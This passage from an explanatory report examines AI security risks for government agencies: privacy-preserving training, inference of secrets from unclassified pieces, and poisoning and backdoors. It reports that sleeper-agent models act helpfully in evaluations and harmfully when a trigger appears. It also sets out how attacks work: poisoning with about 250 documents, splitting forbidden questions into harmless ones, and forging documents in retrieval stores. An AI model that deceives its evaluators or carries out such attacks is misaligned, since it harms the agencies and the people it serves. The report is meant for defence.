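
Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with one billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give its guarantee as ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They tested about a million pieces of training text and detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some. The price was a large loss of ability:

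| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, released 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about five years behind models trained without differential privacy. The noise can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on articles about recent AI products and checked the claims it then made. On average, 37.7% were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning. The model made false statements about what it had failed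 to learn instead of leaving it out.

An agency can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone, which takes far less computation than training a whole model. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted none of their planted values in 9,600 tests across four models, even when a value appeared 50 times in the training data. But the Llama model's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%. Gemma 2's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 74%. The protection covers only the stage of training that uses it. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, they recovered 46% of the values that appeared 50 times.

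### A fact in many files

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence at a time. The model's developers note that some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, and that the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

This matters because an office's secrets rarely stay in one file. The most the ministry would pay for the quay might appear in the internal note, the minutes of two meetings and two emails. Removing any one of these would barely change the model, since it would still learn the figure from the other four. The training can therefore satisfy the definition even though the model learns the secret.

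The mathematical guarantee also weakens when a fact is repeated. If a fact appears in k records, the limit on its influence grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 2 and five files, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would allow a suspicion of 1% to rise to more than 99%, though an attacker may not achieve this. The 50-copy tests by Noor and colleagues went far beyond any meaningful formal protection and still recovered no data. But they tried only one most-likely answer and ten random ones for each value, so a more determined attacker might do better.

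Poisoning the training data may help attackers extract records. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that tampering with part of the training data can make a different record, which the attacker has never seen, easier to extract. Differential privacy stopped the paper's first attack but not a later version.

In principle, the ministry could protect every file about the quay as a single unit, but someone would first have to find them all, including those that mention the quay only in passing, and the larger unit would need more noise. The method also treats a recurring secret the same way as recurring knowledge that the ministry wants the model to have. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in training, so enough noise to hide a figure in five files would also hide useful facts that appear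 equally often.

### Duplicates, filters and unlearning

Removing duplicates takes little effort and should come first. The studies reviewed in *FictionalQA* found that it reduces memorisation and often also improves the model. In Noor and colleagues' results, extraction from Gemma 2 fell from 90% with ten copies to zero with one, which suggests how much a ministry might gain. However, the usual software compares passages of text, not the facts in them, so it will delete a second copy of the internal note but keep the minutes that give the same sum in other words. Removing duplicates also does not prevent the repetition that comes from training on the same files several times.

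An output filter compares the model's answer with protected text and blocks the answer if it matches. Filters do stop some extraction, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to them. But Ahmed and colleagues found settings that avoided the filters of commercial services and still recovered long passages. A filter also needs a list of what to protect, which may itself be the most sensitive file an agency holds. If someone steals the weights, the filter gives no protection, because the thief can run the model without it.

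Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on particular data. It appeals to an agency that discovers a secret file in its fine-tuning set. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes how a model that does well on standard unlearning tests may still reveal that data when someone rephrases the question or asks for a role-play. *REBEL* (2026) reports similar failures under jailbreaks and cites work in which supposedly forgotten text reappeared when researchers sampled many answers instead of taking only the most likely one.

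Another way to test unlearning is to train the model briefly on the removed data and see how fast the knowledge returns. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), it returned rapidly after unlearning with several common methods. The paper's own method resisted better, but not as well as retraining without the data. Both of the leading methods compared in *BLADE* (2026) also deteriorated under such a test. An attacker who can retrain a model on the secret already has the secret, so these results show only that traces remain in the weights. The rephrasing and sampling tests show that people without the data can sometimes reach those traces.

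The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the file. This is rarely practical for a model that cost hundreds of millions to build. But a ministry that fine-tuned a bought model on a few thousand letters can remove the letter and repeat the fine-tuning from the supplier's original weights, provided it kept those weights and a record of which files it used. It must also find and delete every copy of the old version.

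### Keeping sensitive files out of training

The ministry could instead leave its sensitive files out of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a government to combine a bought model with its own data. The government can fine-tune the model on sensitive files inside a secure environment, or leave the weights unchanged and let the model search a private store. The paper's example of the second approach is SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency that analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way, reportedly 62.5 times faster than before and without passing citizens' information to the model's supplier.

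If the letters never enter the weights, nobody can extract them from there. Permission checks work again, and the ministry can withdraw a letter by deleting it and its code. But the letters now pass through the context, which can leak in other ways. Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation doesn't fix a search tool whose permissions are too broad, and that access rules on the store don't protect secrets kept elsewhere.

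A model that only searches the ministry's files is also less useful than one trained on them. It can answer from the passages it finds, but it doesn't learn habits that run through thousands of letters, such as how senior officials refuse a grant without giving offence. When a search misses the right file, the model has no training on the ministry's work to fall back on. The ministry could avoid part of this loss by fine-tuning on published or invented letters and leaving the real correspondence in the store, because tone and layout don't depend on secrets. Someone would have to write or check those letters, and the model still couldn't answer questions about the quay until a search found the file.

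## Classified conclusions drawn from unclassified pieces

Pentagon officials told GAO in 2025 that a generative model could combine unclassified information from its training data and unintentionally output classified information. Keeping classified files away from the model would not prevent this, nor would permission checks and labels, because the model would be combining unclassified pieces that the user is allowed to see. The officials also said it remains unclear how these systems arrive at certain outputs, so an agency might struggle to trace which pieces went into an answer. GAO reported this risk as a concern and gave no example of it happening.

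### The rule on compilations

Under the executive order that Obama signed in 2009, US officials may classify a combination of unclassified facts if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that none of them reveals on its own. The new information must also meet the ordinary standards for classification. The government must own, produce or control it, it must concern a listed subject such as military plans or the vulnerabilities of installations, and an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, the official must leave it unclassified.

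In the Pentagon, only senior officials with written authority can decide that unclassified facts become classified when combined. DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires them to list such combinations in a guide for each programme, which staff consult when they mark documents. A combination qualifies only if it reveals something the separate pieces do not, so a large collection of data does not qualify by size alone. Items that are already classified can also combine to reach a higher level, as when several Confidential facts add up to a Secret one.

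These guides cover only combinations that someone has foreseen. A language model can give an official a combination that no guide lists and that the official has no authority to classify. Under the 2009 order, an employee who believes they have produced something that needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. But the employee must first suspect that a paragraph is sensitive even though every document it draws on is marked unclassified.

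### Four notices about a quarry

Suppose a government is secretly building a protected communications centre in a disused quarry, and four facts about it are open to anyone:

- The defence budget includes a sum for "continuity of communications", to be spent by March.
- A defence contractor advertises for electricians with a high security clearance to work in a northern county until March.
- The county council closes the lane to the quarry at night so that a company can lay power and fibre-optic cables.
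- A port announces that two very large generators will travel by road to the same quarry.

Each piece has an innocent explanation. Quarries reopen, hospitals and data centres buy generators, and defence contractors regularly hire. A reader who has all four pieces can make a good guess at what the government is building, where it is and when it will open.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 building projects in the country could be the secret one, and that each fact fits a fifth of them. One fact leaves 200 candidates. If the facts are independent, two leave 40, three leave eight, and all four leave one or two. Real clues overlap, so they would narrow the field more slowly, but the security office would face the same difficulty. A filter that blocks any item leaving fewer than 100 candidates would pass all four notices, and one strict enough to block the road closure notice would also block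 most other road closure notices.

Checking combinations of documents instead of single documents soon becomes impossible. A store of 50,000 documents, about the size of the policy library that the Pentagon connected to GenAI.mil, contains roughly 260 quadrillion groups of four. The agency could instead check the model's answers for mentions of the site. That check requires a list of secret sites, and it fails if the user asks about each fact on a different day and draws the conclusion without the model.

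### Trackers and reconstruction

Database researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s. Statistical offices wanted to publish totals about groups without revealing anything about individuals, and an obvious safeguard was to refuse questions about very small groups. Suppose a personnel database blocks questions about fewer than five people, and someone wants the salary of the only engineer in an office of 12. They ask for the total salary of the whole office, then for the total of everyone there who isn't an engineer. Both groups have at least five people, so both questions are allowed, and the difference between the two totals is the engineer's salary.

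This trick requires some knowledge of the person. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, found a version that requires none. Let C be the small group that the database protects and T any group of moderate size. The attacker asks for four counts, all of which the database allows, and computes

count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) − count(T) − count(not T)

Together, the first two counts include everyone in C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total number of people from their sum leaves the number in C. If 3 of a ministry's 1,000 staff work at the quarry, and T is the 600 staff with permanent contracts, the first two counts might be 601 and 402. Their sum is 1,003, and subtracting 1,000 gives 3, the number the database had withheld. Denning and colleagues showed that almost all databases contain a suitable group T, and that it is usually easy to find.

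The database could add small errors to its answers, so that an attacker learns nothing from small differences between them. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large the errors must be. In their model, each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1, such as whether they hold a certain clearance. An attacker may ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1, and every answer is within some error E of the truth.

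If each answer is off by at most E and the attacker can ask about every possible group, they can recover all but at most 4E of the values. They look for any assignment of 0s and 1s that fits every answer to within E. The true count for the group of people this assignment wrongly marks as 1 is zero, so the database's answer for that group was at most E. The assignment's count for the group, which is the number of people in it, can exceed that answer by at most E, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E people are wrongly marked as 0.

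Asking about every group is impractical, since 10,000 people can form 2^10,000 groups. Dinur and Nissim's main result is that if the errors are much smaller than √n, a computer can recover nearly all the values in a reasonable time from the answers to only about n(log n)² randomly chosen questions. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so answers that are usually off by five or ten would give little protection. The attack requires many accurate answers, so an owner who limits the number of questions can protect the data with less noise. Differential privacy grew out of this line of work.

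The theorem covers counts over a fixed list of people. It gives no figure for an assistant that writes prose about thousands of mixed documents, where nobody can state the size of the error in advance. Agencies still want such an assistant to meet the two conditions, by giving a great many answers that are nearly always right.

### What language models add

Combining scattered facts used to take a skilled analyst and a lot of time. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as age, income and home town. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, at around a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and in a small fraction of the time. Few of the comments stated these facts outright. One writer, for example, complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with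 Melbourne. When software removed explicit personal details from the comments, the model was less accurate but still identified the location more than half the time.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) went from guessing people's attributes to naming them. Their system extracts identifying details from an anonymous account's posts, uses embeddings to search a large set of named profiles for similar ones, and has a model compare the best candidates. In the most successful setting, it identified 68% of the accounts at 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the matches it made were correct. The best method without a language model identified almost none at that precision.

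Both studies concern private individuals, whose details researchers can check. Nobody can publish a similar test with real state secrets, so the success rate for sites like the quarry is unknown. But the steps are much the same: picking out weak clues in ordinary text, finding other records that fit them, and judging which explanation fits best.

A user can also combine the pieces outside the system. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who use their own unrestricted model to split a forbidden question into harmless ones. A more capable, restricted model answers these, and the attacker's model combines the answers. The researchers measured how far the answers moved the attacker's beliefs towards the forbidden answer, and found that this method extracted dangerous knowledge more effectively than conventional jailbreaks. They also proved that any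 defence that limits such leakage must make the model less useful, because the same harmless answers are useful to honest users.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) measured a similar division of labour in programming. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together produced deliberately vulnerable code 43% of the time, although neither exceeded 3% alone. Both models are now old, and better training may have changed these rates, but it cannot rule out the method because the stronger model receives only requests it should accept.

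### What an adversary can do with public data

A foreign intelligence service can use its own model instead of the government's assistant to read public data such as road closure notices, without anyone logging or refusing its questions.

The Pentagon's own publications and its staff's online activity give attackers plenty of material. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) describes how phones, online accounts, ships and aircraft leave traces that anyone can collect and combine into a profile. In one scenario, an attacker uses press releases, news reports, social media posts and ship coordinates to predict an aircraft carrier's route, then targets the ship with uncrewed craft or sabotages it in port. In another, an attacker buys data from brokers to identify and harm military personnel and their families.

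GAO invented these scenarios, so they don't show that anyone has carried out such an attack. But its investigators found the kind of real material an attacker would want. GAO director Kirschbaum (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about a social media post with parachute training videos that showed the inside of the aircraft and the paratroopers' equipment.

GAO found that nine of the ten Pentagon organisations it examined did not consistently train staff about these risks in all the relevant security areas. Eight had not assessed the threats in all four required areas, and most looked only at operations security, the practice of controlling details that could reveal military plans. The Pentagon fully accepted 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and partly accepted the other.

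The argument that an adversary can compile the pieces itself is much older than language models. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex, used it to oppose classifying compilations at all. Quist argued that if every piece is available, keeping the assembled version secret costs money, protects nothing and makes staff take other markings less seriously. The remedy was a "keystone" principle, which holds that if the whole picture is secret, at least one piece of it must be secret too. For the quarry, officials would decide before publication which notice reveals the most, and might, for example, leave the quarry's name out of the port's announcement.

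The 2009 order lets officials classify a compilation whose parts are all unclassified, contrary to Quist's general rule. Quist's advice is still sound for facts that are already public. Stopping the government's assistant from combining them would inconvenience officials, but an adversary could still combine them with its own model, so the effort is better spent before publication. It is hard to choose which item to withhold, because Quist expected officials to consider every inference that an expert could draw from the new item and everything already public. Few offices could do that by hand, but a government could now have its own model attempt the inference before a notice is published, and withhold the notice if it would reveal the classified conclusion.

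Quist also made an exception that covers much of what a language model does. A clerk who sorts public records into a list adds no new information, but an expert does by selecting the reliable items and commenting on them. Quist agreed that officials should classify the result if the added judgement is itself sensitive. A model that only lists four notices does the same work as the clerk, but one that also explains that they point to a communications centre adds judgement, as the expert does.

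### Files that are unclassified but unpublished

An internal assistant adds to the danger mainly because it can search files that are neither secret nor public, such as duty rosters, purchase orders, travel claims and fault reports. Agencies hold enormous numbers of these. An outsider with a powerful model can guess that the quarry holds a communications centre. An insider might use the assistant to find out how many guards work there at night, how much fuel the generators store and which part keeps failing. Perhaps no office had put these facts together before, because each kept its own records and few people had a reason to search them all.

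The conclusion may also appear on a system that isn't allowed to hold it, which is called a spillage. This happens if a tool approved only for unclassified work, such as the military version of ChatGPT, works out a classified fact and includes it in its answer.

Someone who steals unclassified files can combine them elsewhere. On 24 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* a breach of an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies. A person familiar with the matter said the disruption had been resolved and had not affected classified systems. That is reassuring about the classified files, but it leaves open what an intruder could infer from any unclassified files they copied.

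The Pentagon is also bringing AI into the classification process. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that an October memo ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. The current process is slow and error-prone, with a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, but that faster declassification may also give adversaries more fragments to combine. A tool that judged each document separately would pass all four notices about the quarry.

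The government could also withhold more of the fragments. In July the Pentagon asked Congress for power to keep some unclassified records from the public (CBS News, *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*). According to RCFP, a press freedom group that opposes the plan, the power would cover only records that are both controlled unclassified information and national security information, and the defence secretary would have to determine in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest. This could keep some useful pieces from an outside compiler, but it would also reduce public scrutiny. It would not stop an insider, whose assistant could still search the withheld records.

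An agency can apply the keystone principle to internal files through permissions. If only the quarry's managers can retrieve the guard rota and the fuel orders, nobody else's assistant can combine them with the rest. But someone still has to identify in advance which files to restrict, and every restriction limits the searching across offices that made the assistant worth buying.

The agency can also watch for people who collect the pieces one by one. A 1982 US court case, which Quist recounts, depended partly on whether this would work. A reporter had asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units, and an Army regulation at the time described a single unit's rating as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, reasoning that different people could request them one at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt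 "at a very early stage". It won on appeal, though largely because the court deferred to its reading of its own regulation.

An assistant's log makes this kind of monitoring easier than paper requests did, because software can compare one user's questions over several months. This comparison would work less well if four colleagues each asked one question, or if one official asked only about the guard rota and found the other pieces on the web.

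## Poisoned training data, document stores and model files

A ministry that monitors its assistant's logs can notice suspicious questions, but it won't catch someone who tampered with the model before delivery. That person may have finished months earlier and need only wait for an input that triggers the tampering.

### Where an adversary can write

A model passes through many hands between the public web and a government network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), closes a research programme on hidden behaviour in AI run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it builds on. An adversary can write to the ministry's system at five points:

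| Point of entry | Who can write to it | Remedy after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects | Filter the data and retrain, which is rarely practical |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors, and outsiders whose letters are in the files | Remove the examples and repeat the fine-tuning |
| Model files | The supplier's staff, or an intruder who alters a file | Install a clean copy, if one exists |
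| Updates | The same people, after the ministry has finished its first tests | Return to the previous version |
| Document store | Staff, and outsiders whose mail the software files | Delete the document and everything copied from it |

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model file can carry an attack in its code or in its weights. Ordinary malware scanners can look for malicious code, but poisoned weights contain none. Natanzi and Tang add that an attacker can tamper with the smaller parts that come with a model, such as adapters (extra weights that adjust its behaviour) and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A ministry that checks only the main file would miss these changes.

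### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

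The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated each combination three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

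Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A text has a perplexity of 50 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of one in 50. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

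The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. A ministry therefore can't rely on thousands of genuine letters to offset a few poisoned ones. This is probably partly because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

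One person can write 250 documents. If poisoning instead required 0.1% of the training data, as in one earlier experiment, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the study's average length for the 13-billion-weight model, and about 6.5 million for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens. If the number stays constant, a developer who collects more of the web also gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

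The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. If a developer keeps 1% of the pages it collects, the attacker has to publish about 25,000 to get 250 through. But some sources are easier to exploit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set.

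The experiment tested very simple behaviour, such as writing gibberish, which is a nuisance that officials would notice. Leaking a file only under particular conditions is harder for an agent to learn, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether teaching it would take more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers give a finished model, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any in the study. There is good evidence that a larger training set does not dilute a simple backdoor, but it remains unproven that 250 web pages could make a government's assistant act against the government's interests.

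### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers try a sample of inputs, and an attacker chooses a backdoor trigger that the sample is unlikely to contain. Suppose the trigger is a random string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who tried a million of them would have about a one in 200,000 chance of finding it. Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor either, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

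A trigger can also be something ordinary, such as the current year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models that behaved helpfully in evaluations but harmfully when such a cue appeared in their instructions, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour persisted through three standard kinds of safety training: further fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

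Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors after pretraining, so their results do not show that backdoors from poisoned web text would be equally durable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. It also reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. A ministry could use such probes as an alarm without finding the trigger, although the published results come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

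Fine-tuning a model can activate its hidden behaviour, according to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A ministry might test a bought model, find nothing wrong, and then activate such behaviour by fine-tuning the model on old letters. It would have to repeat the tests on the fine-tuned version it uses.

### The undetectability theorem

Some backdoors are impossible to find with any practical test, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They studied classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, written +1 and −1, such as a bank's program for approving loans. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h. A dishonest trainer produces another classifier, h̃, and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input x very slightly into an input x′ for which

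h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

A loan applicant who pays the trainer could then learn which digits to change in an application to get it approved. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier when testers can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature for the rest, and reverses the answer if they do. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so testers cannot find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

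Someone who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from testers who have the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers the algorithm starts from. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, those that use Random Fourier Features and networks with a single hidden layer. For the Fourier models, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the networks, it assumes that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard.

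Neither model resembles a large language model, so the stronger theorem does not prove that someone could hide a backdoor this well in ChatGPT. It does rule out a scanner that works on every kind of model, provided the assumptions hold.

An outsider who can only poison training data has much less power to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on m examples makes a model follow the rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with m correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover it. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

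Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule depended on a simple secret, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard. This offers an agency limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and an agency that hasn't yet found an attack has none. The result also doesn't apply to a supplier's employee who can write directly to the weights or choose the random numbers.

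Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verified training, in which the supplier proves that it ran an agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. The proof takes much more work than the training. The buyer must also be able to specify the procedure, but a ministry that buys a finished model usually can't. Briefly retraining the delivered model isn't a dependable cure, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

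### What scanners find

IARPA's programme began in 2020 and tested two main ways to find backdoors. One looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was fast but much less effective on large, complex models. The other, trigger inversion, worked backwards to find an input that set off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach but needed far more computation. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models accept too many inputs for traditional detection to work, and that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. They also found "natural" Trojans, accidental shortcuts that attackers can exploit, so a scanner's alarm does not prove sabotage.

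Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for triggers by exploiting memorisation. A backdoored model tends to reproduce the examples that poisoned it when prompted with the markers that normally separate turns of a chat. The scanner collects this text and tests fragments of it as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger phrase.

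*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose triggers produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models had up to 14 billion weights. In a harder test on six models trained to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

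In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised poison in their own backdoored model, and tried a method that does not depend on memorisation. They trained a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger, so prompts on which the two models still differ may point to the trigger.

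One of their test models gave politically slanted answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On one measure, prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 3.7 for near misses. A model triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter was much easier to detect, with corresponding scores of 204 and 3.7. The method produces clues only if the test prompts come close to the trigger. The researchers had added a few related topics by hand, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for might be less successful.

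Both scanners need the model's weights, so an agency that rents access to a commercial model has to ask the supplier to run the scan. The scan then helps against poisoned web text but less against a dishonest employee at the supplier.

### False facts in a document store

An attacker who can add a document to the ministry's store does not need access to the model's training. The document can take effect at the next search, whereas poisoned web text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and releases that model.

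A forged document can mislead the model without containing hostile instructions. Suppose the person posing as the port manager sends a summary of "revised grant rules" in which the ministry pays 80% of the cost of quay repairs, when the real limit is 50%. The software files it with the other correspondence. A month later an official asks what share the ministry pays, and the search returns three passages, including the forgery. The model may well repeat the false figure, especially if the forgery answers the question more directly than the real rules do. A filter for prompt injections would find nothing, because the text contains no instructions.

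The attacker has to get the search to return the forged document and the model to base its answer on it. Writing the document around questions that officials are likely to ask helps with both. The forgery also makes up a third of the retrieved text, so it has far less text to compete with than a poisoned web page, which is a minute part of a training set.

The error can spread once someone acts on it. If the assistant drafts a letter that offers 80% and an official signs it, the software files that letter too. The next search may then return a genuine ministry letter containing the false figure, even if someone has deleted the forgery. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may also copy the figure into them. Natanzi and Tang list outdated documents as another weakness of such stores, and an old version of the grant rules could mislead an official in the same way without any attacker.

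They recommend lists of approved sources, labels that record where each passage came from, and checks that documents are current. The ministry could let the assistant answer questions about grant rules only from a collection that the grants office maintains. This would keep out the forgery without relying on software to check whether it is true. But maintaining the collection takes work, and an insider with permission to edit it could still insert a false rule. The ministry would therefore need to keep earlier versions and have a second official approve changes.

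### State media in training text

Some governments already put large amounts of text where developers will collect it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's main purpose was apparently to get into training data rather than to reach human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found its articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. It also found signs that models had absorbed them.

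Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims differ widely. The monitoring company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots did so in 33% of answers to relevant prompts. A later study of four chatbots found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the Australian university UTS (2025). The two studies used different prompts. Chatbots can also find these sites by searching the web, so a false answer does not show that the claim was in the training data.

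The evidence is stronger for Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training set with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the training set's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Commercial models could also complete 3% to almost 10% of phrases distinctive of this material, which suggests they had trained on it.

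The researchers further trained the open model Llama 2 13B on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial models also answered questions about China's institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. This difference could reflect general differences between Chinese and English writing, but the training experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation.

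Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. It involves no trigger, so a backdoor scanner would not detect it. An intelligence analyst who asks a question in Chinese might get a more favorable answer without noticing. Asking the same question in several languages can reveal the difference.

Blocking official websites would remove only some of the material, because other sites had copied it. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, also filtered Russian text by topic, which catches copies but can remove honest writing on the same subjects. Even a small amount of false text may affect a model. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites research in which replacing 0.001% of the medical text in a training set with misinformation led to harmful answers that standard tests did not detect.

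### Signatures, records and several suppliers

Signing a model file protects it on the way from the supplier to the ministry. The supplier computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The ministry computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints will not match. But if an employee poisoned the model before the supplier signed it, the signature will still be valid.

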